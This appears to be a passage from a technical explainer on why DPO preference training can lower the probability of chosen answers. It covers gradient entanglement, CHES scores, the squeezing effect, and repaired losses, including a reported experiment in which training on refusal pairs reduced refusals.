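Without the inner product, the chosen answer would always rise and the rejected one would always fall. The inner product enters because the step that lowers the rejected answer also changes parameters on which the chosen answer depends, and the reverse. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling *gradient entanglement*. There are three possible outcomes:

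| Inner product ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both ‖g⁺‖² and ‖g⁻‖² | Rises | Falls |
| Larger than ‖g⁺‖² but smaller than ‖g⁻‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| Larger than ‖g⁻‖² but smaller than ‖g⁺‖² | Rises further | Rises |

The chosen answer's probability cannot fall while the rejected answer's rises, because the margin between them changes by C · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. DPO improves this margin in all three cases.

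Suppose g⁺ has length 2, g⁻ has length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5. Their inner product is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3, so the chosen answer rises by (4 − 3)C = C and the rejected one falls by (9 − 3)C = 6C. If the cosine is 0.8 instead, the inner product is 4.8, and both answers fall, the chosen one by 0.8C and the rejected one by 4.2C.

A step on a pair lowers the probability of its own chosen answer when the cosine between the two answers' gradients is greater than ‖g⁺‖/‖g⁻‖. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the rejected answer's gradient has to be longer than the chosen answer's, and the two have to point in similar directions. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected answer's gradient is often longer. One likely reason is that SFT on the chosen answers makes the model confident about their tokens, which then contribute little to the gradient. Another is that the rejected answer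 may have more tokens, each of which adds a term to its gradient.

Two answers can have similar gradients because they share wording. Suppose the chosen answer is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected answer is "Negative sentiment based on my judgement". DPO can raise the probability of "Positive" and lower that of "Negative" with little conflict. But it also pushes up the probability of "sentiment based on my judgement" after "Positive" and pushes it down after "Negative", and the model uses much the same parameters for both. If the model gives these words a slightly lower probability after "Negative", the downward push is stronger, and the words become less likely in both answers.

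Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this in a simplified model, for answers that differ in one token. In the chosen answer, the tokens before the difference keep the same probability, the differing token becomes more probable, and the tokens after it become less probable. The more shared tokens follow the difference, the more probability the whole answer loses. Following Pal and colleagues, they assume that the shared tokens are at least as probable in the chosen answer as in the rejected one.

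They then tested the idea on GPT-2 small, which they trained to label the sentiment of tweets. In one dataset the answers were just "Positive" or "Negative", and in others the same words followed both labels. The chosen answer's log-probability rose when the answers were single words, fell when "sentiment" followed the label, and fell further when a longer phrase did. The cosine between the two answers' gradients fit this pattern. It was negative for single words and positive for the longer answers, and it increased with the number of identical words. For individual tokens, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of some identical words were almost parallel.

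These answers are nearly identical by design, unlike most real pairs. Yang and colleagues computed the inner product of the two gradients for pairs in the UltraFeedback test set, using Llama 3-8B after SFT, and found that it was positive in 71.4% of them. But the chosen answer's probability falls only if the inner product also exceeds ‖g⁺‖². The averages they report imply that the mean inner product was less than a fifth of the mean of ‖g⁻‖². A first step on a typical pair would therefore still have raised the probability of its chosen answer, unless the chosen answers' gradients were less than half as long as the rejected ones'. This calculation is only a rough guide, because a few pairs with very long gradients may dominate the averages.

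An experiment by Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, suggests that much of the fall comes from training on other pairs. When they took one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen answer's probability rose and the rejected answer's fell. Most other answers' probabilities hardly changed, although one answer similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. They then took one step on a whole set of pairs at once, and the probabilities of many chosen answers fell.

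Kim and colleagues also prove that if answers did not affect one another, an answer's probability would rise whenever it wins a larger share of its comparisons than the model currently predicts. A chosen answer that wins its only comparison has a 100% win rate, higher than any model predicts, so its probability should always rise. The single-pair experiment matches this prediction, but the experiment with many pairs does not. They attribute the discrepancy partly to correlations in meaning between answers. Lowering the probability of one prompt's rejected answer may also lower the probability of similar answers to other prompts, including some chosen ones.

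The theoretical analysis by Razin and colleagues also allows for such effects. A chosen answer naturally loses probability if it is the rejected answer for other prompts. But they show that adding preference pairs can also lower its probability when those pairs do not contradict the preference for it.

### Similarity as the model represents it

Calculating full gradients for every pair in a dataset takes a lot of compute, and counting shared words is imprecise. Razin and colleagues looked for a more accurate predictor that needs less compute, using the vectors from which a language model computes its probabilities.

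At each position, the network turns the text so far into a vector called the *hidden embedding*. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its *unembedding*, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. Razin and colleagues simplify the network by treating the hidden embeddings as parameters that training can adjust directly, and they study training in very small steps.

Their first theorem covers a single pair with one-token answers. The chosen token's probability is pushed down if its unembedding has a large inner product with the rejected token's, which means that the model represents the two tokens similarly. Other tokens also push it down if their unembeddings point in the direction of the chosen unembedding minus the rejected one, and they have more effect the more probable they already are.

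Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with unembeddings of (2, 0) for the chosen token, (2, −1) for the rejected one and (0, 2) for a third. Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and only the hidden embedding moves. DPO pushes it along the difference between the chosen and rejected unembeddings, which is (0, 1). If it moves by (0, 0.5), the chosen token's logit does not change, the rejected token's falls by 0.5 and the third token's rises by 1. The new probabilities are 0.47, 0.10 and 0.43. The chosen token's probability falls because the chosen and rejected unembeddings are so similar that subtracting one from the other removes almost everything characteristic of the chosen token, and the direction that remains happens to favor the third token.

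Gradient entanglement is another way to describe the same event. In this example, the inner product of the two gradients with respect to the hidden embedding is 0.4, while the squared length of the chosen token's gradient is 0.2.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen answer's probability rises when both answers are a single token, but they assume that the hidden embeddings are frozen and that training changes only the unembeddings. Under that assumption, a training step raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's and leaves the others unchanged. In a real network, training changes both the hidden embeddings and the unembeddings, and whether the chosen token's probability rises depends on which change has the stronger effect. The chosen word's probability rose in the GPT-2 experiment but fell in every run of Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments on three other models.

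For answers of many tokens, another of their theorems adds the influence of the hidden embeddings. It compares the hidden embedding at every position of the chosen answer with that at every position of the rejected answer, and also compares the chosen answer's positions with each other. When the coefficients in the formula are positive, similarity between the two answers pushes the chosen answer down, and similarity within the chosen answer pushes it up. The coefficients lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that they were mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined, so they set all of them to one. The result is the *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES score:

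CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖²,

where S⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen answer, and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The embedding for a position comes from the prompt and the tokens before it. A higher score predicts a larger fall.

The CHES formula has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement. A training step lowers the probability of its own chosen answer when ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁺‖² is positive. CHES replaces the gradients g⁺ and g⁻ with sums of hidden embeddings, which take much less compute to obtain because they need only one forward pass through the dataset.

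For example, let S⁺ be (3, 1) and S⁻ be (5, 2). The score is 17 − 10 = 7. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers makes it 17 − 29 = −12. The similarity between the answers is the same in both cases, but the score is high only when the rejected answer has the larger sum.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and took five subsets of 512 pairs each: those with the lowest scores, those with the highest, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset with DPO and measured how the log-probability of that subset's chosen answers changed, averaging over three runs. They did this for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B.

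Ranking the pairs by CHES score perfectly matched ranking them by how far the chosen answer's probability fell. Training on pairs with high scores sharply lowered the probability of the chosen answers, and training on pairs with low scores raised it. The results were similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO, a loss with a fixed target margin instead of an ever larger one.

Razin and colleagues repeated the procedure with edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as the cause, and with the inner product of the two answers' final hidden embeddings. Neither measure predicted the fall. In almost all of the subsets selected in these ways, the chosen answers gained probability, and the few losses were small. Shared words clearly did matter in the GPT-2 experiment, and these results do not refute that. Edit distance may predict the fall when the answers are identical except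 for a word, but not for the free-form answers in UltraFeedback, which the model can represent similarly even when their words differ.

In the high-scoring subset, the rejected answer was also often the longer one, while in the low-scoring subset the chosen answer was often longer. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different answers are positive, so each additional token in the rejected answer tends to raise the score. Length could also affect the outcome directly, because a longer rejected answer tends to have a larger gradient, and a longer chosen answer has more tokens that can gain log-probability. The test shows that the score predicts displacement very well, but it does not separate the effect of similarity from that of length. Razin and colleagues use a length-corrected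 version of the score to filter pairs out of a dataset.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that high-scoring pairs, whose answers look almost alike to the model, may still carry useful local information, even if they are unsuitable for a loss that keeps widening the margin. The result for low-scoring pairs is more relevant to the claim about avoidance. With the same loss, the same models and the same β for both answers, DPO raised the probability of the chosen answers when the pairs were sufficiently distinct.

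## Where the removed probability goes

When the chosen and rejected answers both become less probable, the probability they lose goes to other answers. Razin and colleagues call this displacement *benign* if those answers are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they differ from it only in wording, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. They point out that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics, where only a few answers to a problem are correct. Which answers gain probability depends on how softmax responds to a negative update and on which answers were already probable.

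### A negative update on one token

Take a single position in a text, and let token i have logit zᵢ and probability pᵢ. By the definition of softmax, log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Call the rejected token y. The derivative of log p_y is 1 − p_y with respect to the token's own logit, and −pᵢ with respect to the logit of any other token i. A negative update moves the logits against this gradient, so with a step of size s,

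z_y falls by s · (1 − p_y),

every other zᵢ rises by s · pᵢ.

Gradient descent lowers the rejected token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its token's current probability, so more probable tokens gain by a larger factor. If only the rejected token's logit fell, all the other tokens would gain by the same factor. Ren (2025) gives an intuitive reason for the pattern in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. One way to reduce a token's probability is to increase the sum that softmax divides by, and raising the logit of an already probable token increases that sum the most.

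Suppose there are four options with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and we take a step of size 1 against the last. The logits change by +0.60, +0.30, +0.08 and −0.98. Multiplying each probability by e to the power of its change gives 1.093, 0.405, 0.087 and 0.008, which add up to 1.592. Dividing by that sum gives new probabilities of 0.687, 0.254, 0.054 and 0.005.

Only the favourite gained probability. The update also pushed the second and third options upwards, but they lost probability because it pushed the favourite up more. The rejected option lost only 0.015, while the favourite gained 0.087, so more than four fifths of that gain came from the second and third options, which the update did not target.

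Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the *squeezing effect*. They studied a softmax classifier in which training changes only the output layer, and proved that a negative update always lowers the rejected option and always raises the most probable of the others. The fate of the rest depends on the distribution. For a small step, the log-probability of any other option i changes by approximately s · (pᵢ − T), where

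T = Σⱼ pⱼ² − p_y.

An option gains only if its probability is above the threshold T. In the example, the squares add up to 0.457 and T is 0.437, which only the favourite exceeds. The threshold is highest when the distribution is concentrated on a few options and the rejected one is already improbable. If the rejected option is itself the favourite, T cannot be positive, because the sum of squares never exceeds the largest probability. All the other options then gain. Here is the same distribution after a step of size 1 against different options:

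| Option pushed down | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Fourth | 0.687 | 0.254 | 0.054 | 0.005 |
| Second | 0.810 | 0.110 | 0.064 | 0.015 |
| First | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.095 | 0.022 |

Ren and Sutherland demonstrate the same pattern with 50 classes. When all classes were about equally likely, pushing one down spread its lost probability evenly over the others. When a few classes held most of the probability and the update pushed down the top one, the others in that group gained and the unlikely classes hardly changed. But when the update pushed down a class with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, the top class gained a lot and every other class fell, including some that had been fairly likely. A language model's next-token distribution usually resembles these concentrated cases, since few of its tens of thousands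 of tokens make sense at any given point.

### Does squeezing survive the positive half?

A DPO step also contains a positive update, which has the opposite side effect: it lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. If both answers are single tokens following the same prompt, the two side effects cancel exactly, so the step changes only the chosen and rejected logits. If the 0.30 option in the example is chosen and the 0.02 option is rejected, a unit step produces probabilities of 0.399, 0.543, 0.053 and 0.005. The favourite now loses a third of its probability, and the chosen option rises from 0.30 to 0.543.

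Ren and Sutherland suggested that squeezing causes the chosen answer's probability to fall. Razin and colleagues object that in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, with a fixed hidden embedding and single-token answers, the chosen answer never loses probability. Yuan and colleagues also proved this.

Ren accepts the calculation but argues that the cancellation breaks down for longer answers. Once the two answers diverge, the positive updates apply after the words of the chosen answer and the negative ones after the words of the rejected answer, so their side effects fall on different distributions. To test this, Ren trained a small model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. The chosen and rejected sequences were random and equally long. Positive updates alone made the model's distributions flatter, because they raised a different token each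 time. Positive and negative updates of equal strength made them more peaked. Since random sequences contain no preference to learn, the updates themselves must have concentrated the probability.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the same thing in Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of many kinds of answer, including the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to other prompts and scrambled words. With enough training, every kind of answer they tracked became less probable.

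To find where the missing probability went, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen answer. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves from −130 to −90.

This measurement also suggests how a chosen answer can lose probability while the model becomes more confident in its predictions of the tokens along that answer. A typical chosen answer contains many tokens that the model would have picked and some that it would not. Squeezing makes the likely tokens more likely and the unlikely ones less likely. Because log-probabilities have no lower limit, the losses on a few unlikely tokens can outweigh the gains on many likely ones.

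The most likely tokens need not form a good answer, or even a sentence, when put together, because the model predicts each one from the preceding words of the chosen answer, not from the previous most likely token. Ren and Sutherland suspect that the model's growing confidence in these tokens contributes to a known failure in which a model keeps repeating the same phrase. Ren reproduces an answer that repeatedly thanks the user.

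Ren and Sutherland also varied the amount of SFT on the chosen answers before DPO. The tracked answers lost probability faster during DPO after ten epochs of SFT than after one. The threshold predicts this, because longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected answers less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, likewise attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. DPO reduces its weight on such pairs, but often not by enough to stop the rejected answer from disturbing the model.

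### A remedy from curvature

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain squeezing in terms of curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the logits move in a given direction. Softmax has high curvature in directions that shift probability between likely tokens and low curvature in directions that change only the logits of unlikely ones. In the four-option example, the curvature is about 0.41 for raising the first logit while lowering the second, and 0.02 for moving the fourth alone.

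The *residual* is the vector of the model's probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the training token. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, the residual before an update against the fourth is (0.60, 0.30, 0.08, −0.98). A positive update shrinks the residual, fastest in the directions where the curvature is high. A negative update makes it grow by a factor of about 1 + sλ in each principal direction, where s is the step size and λ is the curvature in that direction. The growth is therefore fastest in the directions with the highest curvature, which are those that separate the most probable token from the next most probable ones. As a result, an update against a token that the model hardly ever produces mostly moves probability among the tokens that it often produces.

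The proposed remedy adapts an existing technique, *sharpness-aware minimization*. It moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. Luo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a version of this makes the favourite gain probability more slowly and the rejected option lose it more slowly. Their practical method, *logits-SAM*, moves only the output layer in the first step and adds 2–3% to the training time. When they applied sharpness-aware training to GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the chosen answers gained probability, the rejected ones lost it more slowly, and the most confident ones stopped gaining it.

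The trained models also improved somewhat. On dialogue prompts from Anthropic-HH, Pythia-2.8B beat its SFT starting point 72.3% of the time with logits-SAM and 70.5% with plain DPO. On TL;DR summaries, the figures were 89.6% and 84.2%. Mistral-7B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, rose from 19.0% to 23.1%. But the method needs tuning. Of the four step lengths Luo and colleagues tried on the dialogue prompts, only one had a higher win rate against the SFT model than plain DPO. Sharpness-aware training also tends to help in tasks that involve no negative updates, so these gains are not clean evidence of how much damage squeezing does.

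### Which tokens gain when the representation moves

Squeezing occurs even when the hidden embedding stays fixed. In practice, training moves it too, and Razin and colleagues work out which tokens gain as a result. Their second theorem covers a pair of single-token answers. At any moment in training, the log-probability of another token z changes at a rate proportional to

⟨W_z, W⁺ − W⁻⟩ + c,

where W_z is the token's unembedding, W⁺ and W⁻ are those of the chosen and rejected tokens, and c is the same for every z. Tokens whose unembeddings point in the direction of the difference W⁺ − W⁻ gain the most.

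This difference can have little to do with the meaning of the chosen token. In the earlier example with three unembeddings, the chosen token could be "No", the rejected one "Never" and the third "Yes". Subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" cancels the coordinate they share, which we can think of as negation, and leaves a direction that favours "Yes".

The numbers there are invented, but Razin and colleagues found the same behaviour in real models. They used prompts that present a statement and ask whether the model would say it. After a short round of SFT on one-word replies, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt with one pair of replies, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts. The table gives the average of the largest fall in the chosen reply's probability during a run, along with the tokens that gained most:

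| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen reply's probability | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variant of "No" | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
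| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two replies were opposites, the removed probability moved to other spellings of the chosen reply. These differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, which language models treat as part of the token, so the change would not have mattered to users. When the replies were near-synonyms, some of the probability moved to the opposite answer. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes", although nothing in the data favoured agreement.

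Razin and colleagues split each difference W⁺ − W⁻ into a part along the chosen token's unembedding and a part at right angles to it. The second part was longer for every pair in the table. This fits their explanation, but it holds for both opposites and synonyms, so it cannot by itself account for the contrast between them.

The theorem and the squeezing effect differ on which tokens gain probability. The push on a token's logit depends on the token's current probability in squeezing, and on what its unembedding has in common with the difference between the two answers in the theorem. Both are properties of the model before the update. Even in the theorem, starting probabilities matter for behaviour, because a token that rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ gains a lot of log-probability but still almost never appears.

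### When training to refuse reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens with full-length answers. They took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more often.

The requests were 435 of the 450 unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one. Razin and colleagues trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

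Because the models already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. These pairs are the full-length counterpart of "No" and "Never". On the training prompts, the refusal rates changed as follows:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

The refusal rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The loss improved while the chosen refusals became less likely. After training, the models complied with some requests for which they had originally written two refusals. Helpfulness played no part in this training, so the drop was not the tradeoff between refusals and helpfulness that often occurs in safety-trained models.

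To find out which pairs were responsible, Razin and colleagues trained the models separately on pairs with two refusals and on pairs with none. The refusal rate dropped in both cases. The drop is less surprising for pairs with no refusals, since the chosen answer is itself harmful. But for pairs with two refusals, every positive update was on a refusal, and the models still refused less.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, which are the pairs whose answers the model represents most differently, raised the refusal rates instead. When training used more than about 15% of the pairs, the rates fell again. Another experiment used pairs made from other models' answers, with one refusal and one harmful answer in each. Training on these pairs made the chosen answers more probable, and the refusal rates did not fall.

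The size of the drop varies with the training setup. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. Its rate on the training prompts again started at 80.5%, but one epoch of DPO lowered it only to 77.0%. With logits-SAM, it ended at 81.4%. On the test prompts, DPO lowered the rate from 72.3% to 70.8%, a difference of one prompt out of 65. Filtering out the half of the pairs with the highest CHES scores raised the training rate to 84.6%, and combining filtering with logits-SAM raised it to 93.2%. DPO alone therefore lowered the rate, as in the original experiment, but a developer with these settings might not have noticed.

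Razin and colleagues don't claim that such failures are common. They infer that displacement is often benign in general-purpose chat, because DPO has improved many chat models. An open-ended question has many good answers, so probability that leaves one can easily move to another. But the main alternative to refusing a harmful request is complying, so probability that leaves a refusal can move to a harmful answer.

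### Answers from the model itself

Many developers now train on answers that the model has just written instead of fixed datasets, and squeezing is one possible explanation for why this helps. A model's own rejected answers consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns fairly high probability. Pushing down a likely token lowers the threshold T, so more of the alternatives gain probability and less of it moves from them to the most likely token.

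On-policy sampling also differs from a fixed dataset in that pushing down every sampled token, good or bad, would leave the logits unchanged on average. In the four-option model, the favourite's logit would fall by 0.40 in the 60% of cases in which the model produced it and rise by 0.60 in the other 40%, so its average change would be zero. The same holds for every other logit. Any systematic change must then come from how the annotator or reward model distinguishes good answers from bad. With off-policy data, training can push down the same improbable tokens repeatedly, and the favourite gains each time, whether or not it is good.

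Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared many training methods on small illustrative problems and on full-scale language models. In general, methods that sampled on-policy or included a negative update did better than methods that only raised the probability of answers from a fixed dataset. They attribute both advantages to *mode-seeking*, which means concentrating probability on some good answers instead of spreading it over everything in the data. Squeezing, which concentrates probability on answers that are already likely, can therefore be an efficient way to improve a model if those answers are good.

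Ren and Sutherland later tested the role of the rejected answer's starting probability more directly. They added a step to the usual procedure for Qwen1.5-1.8B on Anthropic-HH: before DPO, they ran SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones. This seems perverse, but it makes the rejected answers likely, as they would be if the model had written them. DPO then started by lowering the log-probability of the most likely tokens instead of raising it, and the other answers they tracked lost probability more slowly. Two other language models compared the result with that of the usual procedure on 1,000 test prompts:

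| Epochs of DPO | Win rate according to GPT-3.5-Turbo | Win rate according to Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the model that had been trained on bad answers was slightly worse, as expected. After DPO it was better, although the two judges disagreed about how much. The comparison has two weaknesses. The extra SFT step doubled the number of examples the model saw, which may itself have helped, and Ren and Sutherland left out answers that had degenerated into repetition. They also suspect that on-policy methods have advantages unrelated to squeezing. They did not track squeezing during on-policy DPO because the answers change with every round, so the evidence that on-policy sampling weakens squeezing in language models is indirect.

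The refusal experiment shows the limits of on-policy data. The models were trained on their own answers, and the training still backfired, while pairs from other models did no harm. In the table for the four-option example, lowering the favourite's probability raised that of every alternative, good or bad. Something similar may have happened with the refusals. They were the models' most likely response, so lowering the probability of some of them, and of others that the models represented similarly, would have made compliance more likely. On-policy data makes a negative update less likely to strengthen the favourite, but it doesn't make the alternatives better. For that, the two answers in a pair also have to differ in the respect that matters.

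### The positive target of a negative update

We can rewrite the negative update in a way that makes its positive side explicit. Remove the rejected token from the model's distribution and rescale the rest to sum to one, so that each remaining token has the probability qᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − p_y). The changes in the logits then become

z_y falls by s · (1 − p_y),

every other zᵢ rises by s · (1 − p_y) · qᵢ.

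A DPO step on two single tokens changes only their logits, raising the chosen token's and lowering the rejected token's by the same amount. The negative update is therefore an average of such steps, in which y is always the rejected token and the chosen token is sampled from the model, with probability qᵢ for token i. In the four-option example, pushing down the last option has the same effect on the logits as training on a mixture of pairs in which the chosen answer is the most likely option 61% of the time, the second option 31% and the third 8%.

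The identity also holds for whole answers and for the parameters of any network, because the gradient of log π(y|x) averages to zero over answers drawn from the model. Pushing an answer down therefore always means training the model to prefer its other answers, in proportion to how likely they already are, and the developer has no control over what those answers are. DPO adds a target that the developer picked, the chosen answer. But when the chosen and rejected answers are very similar, much of the push toward one cancels against the push away from the other, and the model's existing habits have more influence on what it does instead.

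## What happens when the chosen answer's probability is held up

If preference training does too little to build up the chosen answer, a loss that keeps this answer probable should produce a better model. Researchers have proposed many such losses, mostly to counter likelihood displacement, and their experiments also test this prediction. Restoring the chosen answer's probability is fairly easy, but the model's own answers often improve only a little, and sometimes not at all.

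### Repairs to the loss

The oldest repair is to continue SFT on the chosen answers during preference training. Pang and colleagues and several other teams adopted it in 2024. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, name Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models whose developers did the same. The loss becomes

L = L_DPO − α · log π(y⁺|x),

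where α sets the strength of the added term. The push on the rejected answer's log-probability is still β · σ(−βm), but the push on the chosen one is now β · σ(−βm) + α. Cho and colleagues give β = 0.1 and α = 1 as common settings. At the start of training, these make the push on the chosen answer 21 times as strong as the push on the rejected one, and the ratio grows as the margin widens. The procedure is then mostly SFT with a little DPO mixed in.

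Pal and colleagues, who had reported the falling probabilities in *Smaug*, proposed a penalty that applies only when the chosen answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. Their loss, DPO-Positive (DPOP), is

L = −log σ( β · m − λ · β · max(0, log π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁺|x)) ).

The penalty discourages displacement but does not rule it out. If the chosen answer's log-probability has dropped by 1, the loss is still lower than at the start as long as the rejected answer's log-probability has dropped by more than 1 + λ.

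Other fixes reduce the rejected answer's weight in the loss. DPO-Shift, the modified loss from Yang and colleagues, multiplies the change in the rejected answer's log-probability by a factor f slightly below 1. If both answers' log-probabilities fall by 100, DPO's margin doesn't change, but with f at 0.95 the modified margin shrinks by 5, so the loss increases. With f above 1, lowering both log-probabilities equally would reduce the loss. When Yang and colleagues tried 1.05, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

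Bounded DPO, from Cho and colleagues, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and original values, usually in equal parts. An equal mixture can never fall below half the original probability, so lowering the rejected answer's probability can widen the modified margin by at most log 2, or about 0.69. Any further improvement has to come from raising the chosen answer's probability. If the loss on a pair has improved, the chosen answer has kept at least half of its original probability.

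Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, replace the margin with the smaller of two numbers,

min( r⁺, −k · r⁻ ),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities since the start, and k is a constant between 0 and 1. Each step updates only the answer that is lagging behind. They argue that the two halves of DPO differ in difficulty. A model can make a rejected answer less likely by making almost anything else more likely, but to raise one particular good answer it has to work out what the problem requires.

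We can apply these losses to the five rows of the table that introduced DPO's indifference. Here β, α and k are 1, λ is 5, f is 0.95, and Bounded DPO uses an equal mixture:

| Chosen and rejected probabilities | DPO | With SFT term | DPOP | DPO-Shift | Bounded DPO | BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40 (before training) | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60, 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
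| 0.40, 0.10 | 0.22 | 1.14 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 0.20, 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.83 | 2.20 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.04, 0.001 | 0.02 | 3.24 | 7.82 | 0.03 | 1.79 | 2.40 |

The loss is higher in the last row than before training with the SFT term, DPOP, Bounded DPO or BPO. DPO-Shift hardly differs from DPO at this scale, because its effect depends on the very large falls in both answers' probabilities that occur when answers are long. DPOP has the same loss whether the chosen answer's probability rises to 0.60 or stays at 0.40, so it discourages a fall in that probability without adding any incentive for a rise.

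SquaredPO, which Pipano and colleagues introduced in 2026, multiplies each answer's change in log-probability by π_ref/π. In effect, β grows as an answer becomes less probable, which they expect to counteract a fall in the chosen answer's probability. The same factor makes the training push fade much sooner than under DPO. Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen answer's probability hasn't changed, and the rejected answer has become 33 times less probable. The push on the rejected answer is then below 1% of its initial strength, compared with 83% under DPO. Pipano and colleagues report less displacement than with DPO, but describe SquaredPO's performance only as competitive.

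### Probability restored, behaviour little changed

Cho and colleagues compared several of these losses on Qwen2.5 models. They trained on UltraFeedback for IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on a reasoning dataset for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The scores are percentages:

| Loss | Chosen answer's probability | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
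|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Falls | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with SFT term | Rises towards 100% | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | Rises moderately | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | Rises moderately | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

The SFT term raised the chosen answer's probability the most, but on the small model it improved IFEval the least and slightly lowered the GSM8K score. Bounded DPO did best on all three tests. It also kept the model closer to the reference model than DPO or the SFT term did, and its gains could come from that closeness just as well as from the restored probability.

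The evidence is fairly weak. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, and IFEval has 541 prompts, so differences of a point or two can easily be due to chance. The probabilities come from a separate run, in which they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. This setup exaggerates the changes in probability compared with ordinary training.

DPO-Shift gives the clearest test of whether the chosen answer's probability affects behaviour, because only f changes while the data and the amount of training stay the same. With f at 0.95, the perplexity of held-out chosen answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO (see the section on falling probabilities). This large recovery in the chosen answers' probability made no visible difference to how well the models answered. On MT-Bench, Llama 3-8B scored 6.44 with DPO-Shift and 6.51 with plain DPO, and Qwen 2-7B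 scored 6.88 with both.

Raising the chosen answers' probability further made the models worse. With f at 0.5, the scores dropped to 6.12 and 6.15, still above the SFT models' scores but well below DPO's. Yang and colleagues prove that there is a trade-off. When the gradients of the two answers point in similar directions, weakening the rejected half helps raise the chosen answer's probability but usually slows the growth of the margin. They calculated that the margin grew more slowly in 81.7% of UltraFeedback pairs.

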